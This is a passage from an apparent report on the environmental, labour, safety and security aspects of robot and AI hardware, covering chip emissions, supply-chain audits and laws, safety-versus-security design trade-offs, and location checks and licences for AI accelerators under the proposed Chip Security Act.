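The last method lets a company offset electricity it uses on a winter night with solar power generated hundreds of miles away in summer. The method is accepted, but a buyer comparing two companies' chips needs to know whether both used it. The choice of method changes the v6e's calculated footprint by a factor of more than two.

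Schneider and colleagues also divided emissions by the amount of computing. The TPU v4i of 2020 emitted about 460 grams for every 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, and the v6e about 156 grams, roughly a third as much. The fleet-wide figures suggest a fall of about 60% from the v5e to its successor, the v6e, but when they ran two training jobs on both chips, emissions per training step fell by only 39% and 27%.

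Each new chip causes more total emissions than the one it replaces because it is larger and has more memory. Whether better efficiency helps the climate therefore depends on how many chips companies buy and how much they use them.

Everyone who wrote the study works for Google, and some of the manufacturing data is secret, so outsiders can't fully repeat the calculation. The manufacturing figures also come from a model of chip production, not factory measurements. The finding that electricity dominates is still plausible. *EcoServe* (2025) modelled GPU servers that cloud companies rent out and found that parts other than the GPU, such as memory, storage and the mainboard, made up over half of the manufacturing emissions, so counting only the GPU would miss most of them.

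Claims about the total energy use of all data centres need more care. Winter repeats an estimate that they could use as much as 21% of the world's energy by 2030. In 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that they would use just under 3% of the world's electricity by then, and electricity is only part of the world's energy use.

### Water and electronic waste

Chip factories rinse silicon wafers repeatedly in extremely pure water. A common industry estimate is roughly 8,000 litres per wafer, or about 130 litres for each large accelerator chip if the wafer holds 60 of them. Cooling the chip in a data centre uses much more water over its lifetime. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed 176 billion kWh of electricity and 66 billion litres of cooling water in 2023, or about 0.4 litres per kWh. At that rate, the roughly 15,700 kWh attributed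 to a TPU v6e over six years would require about 6,000 litres for cooling, and generating that electricity would use many times more.

The harm from a chip factory's water use depends more on who else needs the water than on how many litres the factory uses. During a drought in 2021, Taiwan's government stopped irrigating tens of thousands of hectares of farmland while chip factories kept running with a reduced supply. Using the same amount of water would have caused little trouble in a rainy year.

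Electronic waste is harder to track because much of it is missing from official records. The UN's *Global E-waste Monitor* estimated that people discarded 62 million tonnes of electronics in 2022, of which only 22% was documented as properly collected and recycled. Informal recyclers often burn cables or use acid to recover metals, which exposes them and their neighbours to lead and other poisons. In 2024 Peng Wang and colleagues estimated that generative AI could add between 1.2 and 5 million tonnes in total from 2020 to 2030, which is small compared with the total for all electronics. Their estimate depends on how long companies keep their servers, and few companies had much experience of retiring AI accelerators when the study was published.

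### What audits can establish

A robot maker usually starts with a supplier code, a set of rules that its suppliers agree to follow. A widely used code from the Responsible Business Alliance, an electronics industry group, limits the working week to 60 hours except in emergencies and forbids charging workers recruitment fees. Auditors visit factories to interview workers and check working hours, pay slips and fire exits. The maker may then publish a due-diligence report on the abuses it looked for and what it did about them.

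Checks on where metals come from focus on smelters. Thousands of mines sell to a few hundred smelters, which supply thousands of manufacturers, so it is much easier to examine the smelters than to trace every capacitor back to a mine. Auditors check each smelter's claims about where it bought its ore, and the industry publishes a list of the smelters that pass.

The smelter's records are reliable only if the mine's records are. ITSCI, a scheme used widely in central Africa, attaches numbered tags to sacks of ore. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness accused the scheme of letting large amounts of smuggled ore enter the legal trade, which ITSCI denied. Later that year the industry body that certifies smelters stopped recognising ITSCI. A tamper-proof digital record would have the same weakness as a tag, because it would preserve whatever the first person entered, even if it was false.

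Studies suggest that audit results depend a good deal on the auditor. In 2016, Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill published an analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations if they had visited the factory before, had less training, or worked in all-male teams. The number of violations reported also varied with who paid for the audit. These are correlations, and some factories may have had fewer violations to find, but the researchers controlled for many differences between factories.

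A randomised experiment gives stronger evidence about how auditors are paid. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met pollution limits, and the plants then polluted less.

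The experiment concerned smoke, which a second auditor can measure again. Auditors who ask about forced labour depend on answers from workers who may fear losing their jobs, so the fund alone would probably improve those audits less. Still, a warehouse operator that receives an audit report should find out who chose and paid the auditor, and whether workers could speak without their managers present.

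### Supply-chain laws

The EU's Forced Labour Regulation will apply from 14 December 2027. It covers products of any kind and origin if anyone used forced labour at any stage of making them or their components. It has no minimum company size (Jones Day, *EU Forced Labor Guidelines*, 2026), so even a workshop that sells ten robots a year must comply. However, it does not let authorities recall products that have already reached users.

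The regulation uses the International Labour Organization's definition of forced labour, which is work extracted under threat of a penalty and not offered voluntarily. The ban would therefore not cover carbon emissions or the poisoning of a chip worker who was free to leave the job. Authorities must prove a violation before they can order a company to withdraw a product and dispose of it. If the part made with forced labour is replaceable, the disposal order covers only that part. A company could then keep a robot and replace its battery, though this may help less if the part is a capacitor soldered to every circuit board.

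The EU Forced Labour Regulation does not require companies to carry out any new due diligence. The European Commission's guidelines recommend a six-step OECD process, but Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on the EU Forced Labour Regulation* (2026) stresses that they are not binding. The final version of the guidelines appeared in September 2026, according to Linklaters' *EU Forced Labour Regulation* (2026). In July, the Commission's website for the regulation still had no channel for reporting suspected cases. It also lacked a database of high-risk regions and products that was legally due on 14 June, as Van Bael & Bellis' *European Commission publishes Forced Labour Single Portal and guidelines* (2026) noted.

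Removing a product from the market does not by itself help the people forced to make it. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) describes a November report in which the organisation, other civil society groups and trade unions asked companies to ensure that affected workers receive full remedies. According to the regulation's preamble, a company may instead leave a region, as buyers did in the Congo, and authorities should consider the consequences for workers.

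The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires companies to look for abuses, including environmental damage, but it covers few companies. The original 2024 version applied to fewer than 3,400 corporate groups based in the EU, according to an analysis by the research group SOMO cited by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A revision in February 2026 cut that number further by limiting the directive to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, and to foreign companies with turnover above €1.5 billion in the EU (European Parliament, *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*, 2026).

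Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law, and companies must comply from July 2029. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, and national law determines whether victims can sue. The revision also removed the duty to adopt a climate transition plan, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Omnibus I CSRD and CS3D simplification* (2026).

Under the revised rules, a company first uses reasonably available information to identify where abuses are most likely and most severe, and then investigates those areas in depth. If abuses are equally likely and severe in several areas, it may start with its direct business partners. A large robot maker therefore can't ignore a mine known for abuses and investigate a well-run circuit board factory instead because it buys from the factory directly. But it may overlook a mine with similar abuses if nobody has published anything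 about that mine.

The EU's regulation on conflict minerals, which has applied since 2021, requires due diligence from importers of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. It covers ores and metals but not finished products, so a company that imports complete robots has no duties under it. The 2010 US law on conflict minerals covers manufacturers listed on a US stock exchange, but it only requires them to investigate and report. In 2017, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced that they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that left out the most demanding part of the report.

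The strictest of these laws is the US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022. It presumes that anything made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region, or by a company on a government list, involved forced labour. Customs officers can stop the goods unless the importer provides "clear and convincing" evidence that no forced labour was used, or shows that the goods have no connection with Xinjiang or a listed company. By January 2025 the list contained 144 companies.

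This presumption largely avoids the problem of identical products, because the importer of a robot with an aluminium arm has to document where the aluminium came from, and the government does not have to find out how a particular factory treated its workers. The disadvantage is that a Xinjiang factory whose workers are willing and well paid would find this extremely hard to prove, since independent auditors can't work freely in the region.

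### Whether this is a property of hardware at all

One could argue that ethical standards don't describe hardware at all, because two identical robots can differ in how the people who made them were treated. The philosopher David Lewis called a property intrinsic if perfect duplicates can never differ in it. A chip's mass is intrinsic in this sense, but the treatment of the people who made it is not. An engineer can't design good treatment into the circuit, test for it or repair it. On this view, "ethical robot" is a confused way of describing how companies behave, and it encourages buyers to look for evidence in the robot instead of in the companies' conduct.

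People often describe objects by their history. A stolen robot is physically the same as one bought honestly, but the police will still take it from its new owner. The Forced Labour Regulation similarly defines a "product made with forced labour" by what happened during its production. Safety is not intrinsic to a robot either, because a robot that is safe in one warehouse may be dangerous in another where people kneel. If only intrinsic properties counted as properties of hardware, safety would have to be excluded too.

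A maker can make a dangerous robot safe by adding a scanner, but no change to a finished robot can undo what happened to the miner. The maker can only compensate the miner and change what it buys or from whom next time. So the warehouse operator needs evidence that a robot was ethically made before ordering it. It is reasonable to call a robot "ethically made" if the term refers to the companies and places involved in producing that particular batch.

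## Design choices that serve one property at the cost of another

A measure that improves one property of a robot can damage another. Encrypting the messages between the warehouse robot's scanner and its safety controller protects them from intruders but also delays them. Lead-free circuit boards are better for the people who recycle them but may be more likely to short-circuit. Engineers call all such choices trade-offs, but the word covers three situations that need different responses:

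- **Contradiction:** no possible design meets both requirements, so somebody has to drop or reword one of them.
- **Competition:** a design could meet both requirements, but they use the same limited money, time or power, so somebody has to decide how much each gets.
- **Apparent conflict:** none of the designs under consideration meets both requirements, but a different design would.

The encrypted messages put security in competition with safety, because encryption delays the robot's stop. Suppose it adds 10 milliseconds to the stopping time. If a person and the arm approach each other at 3.6 metres per second, as in the earlier stopping example, the gap shrinks by another 3.6 cm in that time. The robot therefore has to react when the person is 3.6 cm further away, which is a small drawback compared with the benefit of messages that an intruder can't forge.

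Engineers can easily conclude that two requirements are incompatible when they only appear to conflict, because they have usually considered only a few designs. The IET's *Code of Practice Cyber Security and Safety* (2020) treats most conflicts between safety and security as ordinary design trade-offs. It adds that sometimes neither can be compromised, and engineers must then change the wider design, even if the result costs more or does less.

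### A password on the emergency stop

Suppose visitors keep pressing the warehouse robot's emergency stop as a joke, and the manager asks for a password on it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) rules this out because it requires an emergency stop to work at all times, override the machine's other functions and need only a single human action. Typing a password takes several actions, and the arm could hit someone before the user finished.

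The stop button on an unloading robot cannot be both available to anyone nearby and restricted to authorised staff. A manager can get most of the benefit of a password by letting anyone stop the robot but requiring a password to restart it, which nobody needs to do in an emergency. A camera pointed at the button could identify someone who presses it as a joke. Anyone who can reach the button can still interrupt the unloading.

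Authenticating stop commands sent over a network adds little delay, because the robot can check a digital signature in milliseconds without anyone typing anything. There is little reason to accept unsigned commands from strangers, especially for a humanoid that might fall on someone when it stops. The robot still needs a wired stop button that works when the network or the signature check fails.

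### The door that must open or stay locked

Suppose the warehouse also has a faster robot inside a fenced cell with an electrically locked door. If the lock releases when the power fails, a thief can get in by cutting the power. If the door stays locked, a technician could be trapped inside during a fire.

This conflict is much smaller than it seems. A mechanical handle on the inside can always open the door, while a spring keeps it locked from the outside. The spring also helps safety by keeping people out, because a heavy arm may keep moving briefly after the power fails. ISO (2015) gives the release of trapped people as an example of a protective function that an emergency stop must not impair.

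Safety and security still conflict slightly if the technician is unconscious and cannot reach the handle, because a lock that opens for any rescuer will also open for a thief who pretends to be one. The warehouse could keep a key in a sealed box for the fire brigade and accept that a thief might break the box.

After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, airlines installed cockpit doors that resist force and let the crew overrule anyone entering an access code from outside. In 2015, the Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock out the captain. The IET argues that safety and security both aimed to protect the passengers in this case, and that only the controls conflicted.

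A better lock on the cockpit door would not remove the conflict. If the person in the cockpit has the final say over the door, a murderous pilot can abuse that power, but if someone outside has it, a hijacker can threaten that person. Airlines responded by keeping two crew members in the cockpit at all times, though IET notes that some pilots had previously crashed aircraft deliberately with another person present. The conflict is easier to resolve in the robot cell because someone outside can switch off the robot.

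### The 2017 pacemaker update

In August 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved new firmware, the software built into a device, for pacemakers made by Abbott, formerly St. Jude Medical. Security researchers had found that an attacker near a patient could change the pacemaker's settings or drain its battery. About 465,000 affected devices were in use in the United States. According to the US government advisory *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (CISA, 2017), an attack would have required a high level of skill. Nobody had reported harm to patients.

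The update could itself cause harm. The FDA's notice, reproduced in BioSpace's *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017), gives malfunction rates from the company's earlier updates. The last column of the table shows how many cases to expect if all 465,000 patients had the update.

| Malfunction | Rate | Expected patients |
|---|---|---|
| The update is incomplete and the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | 749 |
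| The pacemaker loses its current settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| The pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | 14 |

If 14 pacemakers failed, fewer than 14 patients might die, because some can manage for a while without a pacemaker. For those who can't, the FDA advised doctors to consider installing the update in a clinic that could provide temporary pacing. Doctors had to install the update in person, which took about three minutes.

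Each patient had about a 1 in 33,000 chance of complete failure from the update. If an attack would be as harmful as a complete failure, the update reduces expected harm only when it lowers the chance of an attack by more than 1 in 33,000. But the FDA had no measured rate of attacks, and Ladkin's objection to giving attacks a probability applies here.

A failed update affects one patient at a time, with a doctor present. If somebody published a working exploit, every pacemaker with the old firmware would become easier to attack on the same day, and many patients might have to wait months for an appointment to get the update. This is a good reason to update early, even if an attack currently seems very unlikely. The FDA and Abbott left the decision to patients and their doctors, to discuss at the next regular visit.

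A patient who already has the pacemaker implanted has to accept either the risk of updating its firmware or the risk of keeping the old firmware. Pacemakers made from 28 August 2017 came with the new firmware, so patients who received them did not face this choice.

*The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients received the update at their next visit, with no pacing failures. This is reassuring but barely tests the FDA's figure, which implies an average of only 0.3 complete failures even in 10,000 updates. A later review, *Remote monitoring of cardiac implantable electronic devices using smart device interface*, says that nobody has reported a patient being harmed by the hacking of an implanted heart device.

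A security measure has probably harmed a patient. Medical Xpress (2022) describes a woman whose Abbott defibrillator wrongly classified an overload of events as a possible cyberattack and switched to backup mode. In that mode, it gave a shock whenever her heart rate exceeded 146 beats per minute, although she had a history of an irregular rhythm with rates above 150 for which it should not have shocked her. Such overloads were most common when the home transmitter had a new software patch but the defibrillator still had old firmware, as in almost 75% of the affected devices.

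### Security patches and safety certificates

Security engineers want to fix a vulnerability immediately, but safety engineers want to check first that the fix won't cause an accident, and checking delays the fix.

Suppose the warehouse robot's supplier releases a security patch every 30 days, but revalidating the robot's safety takes 90 days. The maker can combine patches and revalidate them together, but each patch then waits 90 to 180 days, depending on when it arrives. During that time, an attacker can study the patch to work out what it fixes and attack robots that don't yet have it. Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, point out that several major patches may appear in less time than it takes to analyse a system's safety and security.

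A redesign can remove much of this conflict. If the scanner, safety controller and contactors are separate from the computer that runs the vision model and connects to the network, the maker can patch that computer quickly without revalidating the stopping function. For this to work, the maker has to demonstrate once that the computer can't interfere with the stopping function, and then make sure that stays true. The redesign doesn't help with vulnerabilities in the safety controller itself, for which the operator may have to disconnect the robot from the network until the maker has checked the patch.

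Checking a patch can be difficult if a robot's maker depends on other suppliers. Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues (2020) note in *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* that a supplier may provide a patch only as a finished program, without the source code. The maker then can't easily see what has changed and has to rely more on testing.

Old equipment can stay vulnerable for years. In 2007, a US government laboratory destroyed a 27-tonne generator in a test of a cyberattack now known as Aurora. The attack used protective relays, which were meant to keep the generator from connecting to the grid at the wrong moment. Six years later, according to *Assuring Safety and Security* (Johnson, 2020), only two suppliers offered a device to prevent the attack. Johnson gives the need to recertify safety-related equipment as one general reason for such delays.

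### Test ports that help attackers

An accelerator has billions of transistors but only a few thousand electrical contacts, so engineers can't probe every circuit directly. Instead, they link the chip's internal storage cells into long chains. In test mode, an engineer feeds a pattern of ones and zeros into a chain, lets the chip run for one step, and reads out the result. A wrong bit shows roughly where the defect is.

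The same chain can reveal a secret key if the chip stores the key in those cells or uses it in a calculation whose results pass through them. In 2004 Bo Yang, Kaijie Wu and Ramesh Karri showed how an attacker could use a test chain to recover the key from a chip that encrypted data with DES, then a widely used method.

A chip maker can permanently disable the test port before selling the chip, but then its engineers can't use the port to examine returned chips. That matters for faults that appear only after years of use. The maker could instead erase the keys before the chip enters test mode, or require a digital signature to open the port. The chip can also test itself and report only whether it passed.

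These measures resolve most of the conflict, though they need extra circuits and design work. Some conflict may remain after an accident, when an investigator wants to see exactly what was in the chip's memory. If the chip erases its secrets on entering test mode, it may also destroy evidence.

### Detailed logs and people's privacy

A detailed log helps investigators find out why a robot hit someone, but it also records people who have done nothing wrong. If the warehouse robot has four cameras, each producing 5 megabits per second, they record about 144 gigabytes over a 16-hour day, including footage of workers' breaks and conversations.

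The maker could save only the video from 30 seconds before to 30 seconds after each emergency stop. With 20 stops a day, the log would contain 20 minutes of video, or about 2% of the total. But if the vision model fails to detect a kneeling worker, the robot may not stop, and the video would not be saved. The robot should therefore also save video when its force sensors detect a collision, and keep the latest few hours in temporary memory so that the video is still available if an injured worker reports an accident the sensors missed.

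This redesign removes most of the conflict. The operator can reduce it further by encrypting the recordings and letting managers view them only after an accident, and can often blur bystanders' faces without losing important evidence. Some contradictions remain. For example, the log cannot let an investigator identify the technician who switched off the scanner and also keep the technician anonymous to that investigator.

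Security measures can require more monitoring of workers. Gleirscher and colleagues were investigating how a robot could keep checking who is using it, including by tracking the person's eye movements and heart signals. This would prevent someone from taking over when an authorised worker walks away, but it would give the employer medical information. They suggest informed consent as one way to resolve the ethical problem, but consent is weak protection because a worker may fear losing the job for refusing. A badge that logs workers out when they leave the robot would be less intrusive and might be secure enough.

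### Lead-free solder and tin whiskers

Solder, the metal that joins components to a circuit board, was traditionally a mixture of tin and lead. Lead is one of the poisons that endanger informal recyclers. Since July 2006, the EU's RoHS rules on hazardous substances have limited lead to 0.1% of the weight of each uniform material in most new electrical equipment.

Component makers responded partly by coating electrical contacts with almost pure tin. Such coatings can grow "whiskers", hair-thin metal crystals that may touch a neighbouring contact and cause a short circuit. Adding a few percent lead to the tin largely prevents whiskers.

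In 2005 a tin whisker caused a false signal that shut down a reactor at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut. In 1998 whiskers probably caused the failure of the Galaxy IV satellite, which cut off most pagers in the United States. Both failures happened before the EU limit on lead took effect, in equipment that already used pure tin. They show that whiskers can be dangerous, but not how many failures the limit has caused.

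The requirements "no lead" and "no whiskers" usually compete rather than contradict each other, because meeting both takes extra money or space. The contradiction would be real only if pure tin were the only lead-free option. Engineers can also use other metals, such as a coating of nickel, palladium and gold, or leave wider gaps between contacts.

The EU can grant an exemption from its restrictions on hazardous substances in electronics if a substitute is impracticable or unreliable, or if it would probably do more harm than good to health, the environment and consumer safety overall. One exemption has allowed lead in the solder that connects large chips to their packages, including any single chip of 300 square millimetres or more. Many data-centre accelerators are larger than that. Lead solder reduces mechanical stress because it bends more easily as a chip heats and cools. Exemptions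 last at most five years for most equipment and seven for some, but an existing one stays valid while the European Commission considers a timely request to renew it.

RoHS does not cover some equipment, including pacemakers, spacecraft and weapons. It may not cover the warehouse robot either, because it excludes certain mobile machinery sold only for professional use. But the robot's maker might still get components coated with pure tin, since suppliers have little reason to keep making a separate leaded version for a few customers.

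### Paired parts and locked firmware

Some makers program a device to work fully only if they have approved the serial numbers of its parts, a practice called parts pairing. This could stop the warehouse operator from installing a counterfeit scanner that fails to detect people. But it could also stop the operator from reusing a good scanner from a scrapped robot. If the maker went out of business, there might be nobody to approve a replacement, and the whole robot could become waste.

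In 2024 Oregon banned parts pairing in many consumer electronics sold from 2025. Apple had opposed the ban, arguing that it would force makers to accept parts of unknown origin and weaken security. A few weeks after the governor signed the law, Apple announced that some iPhones would accept used genuine parts, while parts from lost or stolen phones would remain restricted. Much of the apparent conflict between repair and security was therefore not real.

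A robot could similarly check that a scanner is genuine without asking the maker's permission for each repair, and then test whether the scanner detects an object at a known distance. The robot could reasonably refuse to move if its scanner fails the test, but not if the only problem is an unapproved battery cover. A warning would be enough for a part that affects only convenience.

Locked firmware involves a stronger conflict. A robot that runs only software signed by its maker is harder to hack, but its owner can't fix a bug after the maker stops providing updates. Letting the owner change the software contradicts a requirement that only the maker can change it. The maker could instead require that strangers can't change the software, and let the owner add a signing key using a switch inside the locked cabinet. The robot would also have to record the change, so that the maker didn't have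 to answer for an accident caused by the owner's software. This solution fails if the lock is meant to restrict the owner, as with some proposed controls on AI chips.

### How engineers settle conflicts

*Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, by Menon and Vidalis, lists areas where safety and security practices tend to conflict, grouped by stage from requirements to maintenance, with a further group for risk assessment. For example, security engineers add random delays to a chip's calculations to stop an attacker from working out a secret key by timing them, but safety engineers then have to plan for the longest possible delay. After an attack, security staff may want to shut down a system or isolate it for analysis, while safety staff may need it to keep running until everyone is out of danger.

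The list is useful for checking a design, but some of its entries are differences in method rather than conflicts. For example, safety engineers often calculate failure rates and security engineers usually don't, yet both can do their work on the same robot. Menon and Vidalis also acknowledge that an area on the list may cause no conflict in a particular system.

Menon and Vidalis propose defence in depth, using several layers of protection so that one failure does not defeat them all. When two measures conflict, engineers choose one and add another layer to protect the property that choice weakens. For example, they may leave the emergency stop without a password but require one for restarting. This often works, but each new layer costs money and can fail in its own way, and an attacker may defeat several layers together. Menon and Vidalis left a case study of the method for future work.

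In Johnson and Kelly's approach, the safety and security teams work separately but exchange specified information at agreed "synchronisation points". They reject a single combined process, partly because security teams are often small and can't attend every safety meeting. At one synchronisation point, the warehouse robot's security team might propose passwords for all controls, and the safety team would notice that the list included the emergency stop. The teams would also exchange information whenever someone found a new vulnerability.

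Johnson tested parts of this approach in case studies and found "some utility" in linking safety and security risks and identifying gaps in how organisations manage them. Johnson aimed to make arguments about safety and security more robust, and did not measure whether accidents or attacks became less frequent. The approach is still sensible because fixing a conflict in a drawing is much cheaper than fixing it in 5,000 finished robots.

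Other methods compare whole designs. Software architects using the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method examine how well a proposed design meets each goal and where serving one goal harms another. This usually takes about four days. Dependability Deviation Analysis uses prompts to help engineers imagine how a failure in one property could affect the others. Both methods depend on participants knowing enough to recognise these effects.

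The final decision should be in writing. For the delayed patches, the maker might write a trade-off argument that commits it to installing network patches within three days, without repeating the full safety tests. The maker would give the evidence that the network computer can't affect the stopping function, state the remaining risk, and list the options it rejected. It would also name the person who made the decision and specify what would reopen it, such as a new connection between the two systems. IET wants an appropriate authority to resolve genuine conflicts, but warns that the only people responsible for both safety and security may be too senior to understand the details.

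Putzer and Wozniak (2020), in *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, also want engineers to balance conflicting properties. They use a single "Trustworthiness Performance Level" to describe how well each part must perform. This is convenient for the programmer who builds the part, but engineers still need to state in the written argument which property was weakened and who bears the risk.

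Publishing the argument creates another conflict because, as Johnson and Kelly observe, attackers can use a transparent safety argument to find a system's weaknesses. The maker could give the full argument to an independent assessor and publish a version without the details of unfixed vulnerabilities. Workers would then know which risks the maker had accepted on their behalf, but would have to rely on the assessor to judge the omitted details.

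### "Safety first"

Putting safety first works well for the emergency stop but less well for the other conflicts, although many engineers and managers would settle them all that way.

| Case | What "safety first" recommends | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | No password | Pranks interrupt the work |
| Cell door | No clear answer | An open door may expose someone to a moving arm, and a locked one may trap them |
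| Pacemaker | No clear answer | Both the update and an attack could injure the patient |
| Security patch | Revalidate it first | An attacker could injure someone during the delay |
| Test port | Keep it, to find faulty chips | An attacker could use it to make a chip dangerous |
| Logs | Record everything | Workers lose their privacy, perhaps for a tiny gain in safety |
| Solder | Keep the lead if it makes the robot safer | Lead can poison recyclers |
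| Paired parts | Accept only approved parts | The maker can use safety as an excuse to protect its sales |

One objection to giving safety priority is that the rule doesn't help designers choose between two dangers. Boston Scientific pacemakers have a "Safety Mode" intended to keep the heart beating when the device has a problem. *Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients* (2025) reports that the company said in 2023 that this mode could pause pacing for about 20 seconds, and that three patients who depended on their pacemakers had died. The designers could not have used the rule to determine which backup mode was safest.

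The rule also doesn't specify whose safety comes first. A robot buyer may think of warehouse workers, but the solder mainly endangers the people who will take the robot apart years later. If the rule covers only the robot's users, it can be used to justify shifting harm to other people.

Taken literally, the rule also allows any improvement in safety, however small, to outweigh any loss of privacy or security. And it can lead engineers to neglect security problems that later cause injuries. Johnson and Kelly argue that prioritizing safety in the development of safety-critical systems has contributed to an oversimplified view of security.

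Supporters of "safety first" can reply that a simple rule is easy to remember and defend when a manager wants to save money by removing a scanner. An engineer who has to weigh every property against every other may give way to commercial pressure. This is a good argument for putting safety before profit, but a weaker one for always putting it before privacy or the health of recyclers.

A better rule is to set a limit on the risk of injury that no other benefit can override, and to weigh the properties against each other only within that limit. For example, checking digital signatures might raise the dangerous failure rate of the warehouse robot's stopping function from 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, still well within SIL 2, but it would keep intruders from sending false commands. The limit would permit this change, while a literal reading of "safety first" might forbid it even though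 the robot would probably be safer overall. Removing the scanner and relying on the vision model would break the limit, however much money or privacy it preserved, because the model misses people far too often.

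## AI chips that report on or restrict their owners

A chip's security functions usually protect its owner from other people. Some researchers and lawmakers want AI accelerators to have functions that also guard against the owner, by confirming where a chip is, reporting how it is used or blocking it from running without a licence. These are usually called hardware-enabled governance mechanisms. Some may need no new circuits, because a firmware update could build on security features that chips already have.

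The proposals mainly concern chips in large data centres, where companies train the most capable AI models. Suppose a company in Malaysia buys 10,000 of these chips from an American maker. A year later, the US government may want to know whether the chips are still in Malaysia and what they are being used for. It may also want them to stop working if they have been moved elsewhere.

### Location checks, usage reports and offline licences

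*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI chips might report on or restrict their owners, drawing on an August 2024 workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers.

A location check measures how long a message takes. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has, and the server times the exchange. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond and has to travel both ways, so a reply after *t* milliseconds means that the chip's distance *d* in kilometres is at most about

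*d = 100t*

If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from the Malaysian data centre in 8 milliseconds, the chip is within about 800 km, which rules out the Chinese island of Hainan, roughly 2,000 km away. If network congestion delays the reply to 25 milliseconds, the limit rises to 2,500 km and no longer rules out Hainan. Repeated measurements from several landmarks reduce this problem. Locating a chip near a border requires more precision. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, so a landmark in the city would need a reply within 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that satellite links might help in such places.

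To report usage, a chip uses internal meters to count something like clock cycles, then signs the totals. A regulator could use these totals to check whether a developer has passed a legal threshold. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would reach that threshold in about 29 days. Each chip can count only its own share, so the regulator also needs to know which chips worked together. More advanced reports might confirm that a developer ran a safety test or left certain data out of training, without revealing the model or the data.

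An offline licence lets a chip do a fixed amount of work. The provider signs the licence, a meter counts the work, and the chip slows down or stops when the allowance runs out. A licence for 4 × 10¹⁵ clock cycles would last about a month on a chip running continuously at 1.5 GHz. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its chips.

| Function | What other people learn | What they can do to the owner |
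|---|---|---|
| Location check | Roughly where the chip is | Nothing, unless the chip also locks itself in forbidden places |
| Usage report | How much work the chip did, and perhaps what kind | Nothing directly |
| Offline licence | Roughly how much work the chip did, from how often the owner renews | Refuse to renew, so that the chip slows down or stops |

Supporters mainly hope to use these chips to enforce US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, argues that without these checks the government must either restrict exports broadly or accept large-scale smuggling. O'Gara and colleagues also think rival countries could use such functions to check that each was keeping an agreement on AI. They add that chipmakers could use them to stop customers from putting cheaper gaming chips in data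 centres against the maker's terms. This commercial use has little to do with public safety and resembles the parts pairing that Oregon banned.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the main attempt to put location checks into US law. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025. Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, also supports it. He had earlier told Reuters of plans for a bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up.

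The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would accept periodic audits at the buyer's site, certifications by American companies that keep control of their chips, location checks using a landmark server, and other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce may approve. A chip could therefore comply without any tracking function. The draft does not list a licence that a chip needs in order to run among these mechanisms.

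The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), the bill had gained urgency a week earlier, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA chips to Chinese buyers. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's version, which gives the Secretary of Commerce up to a year to require a mechanism on covered chips sent abroad. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. The objection is reasonable because an audit the owner expects is weaker evidence than a surprise one.

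Opponents have questioned whether the technology works. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says NVIDIA's representatives privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to a request to confirm the account. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated timed location checks on NVIDIA's H100 chips. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, but it is still fair to call it untested for a system that might have to cover millions of chips, including many whose owners would rather not take part.

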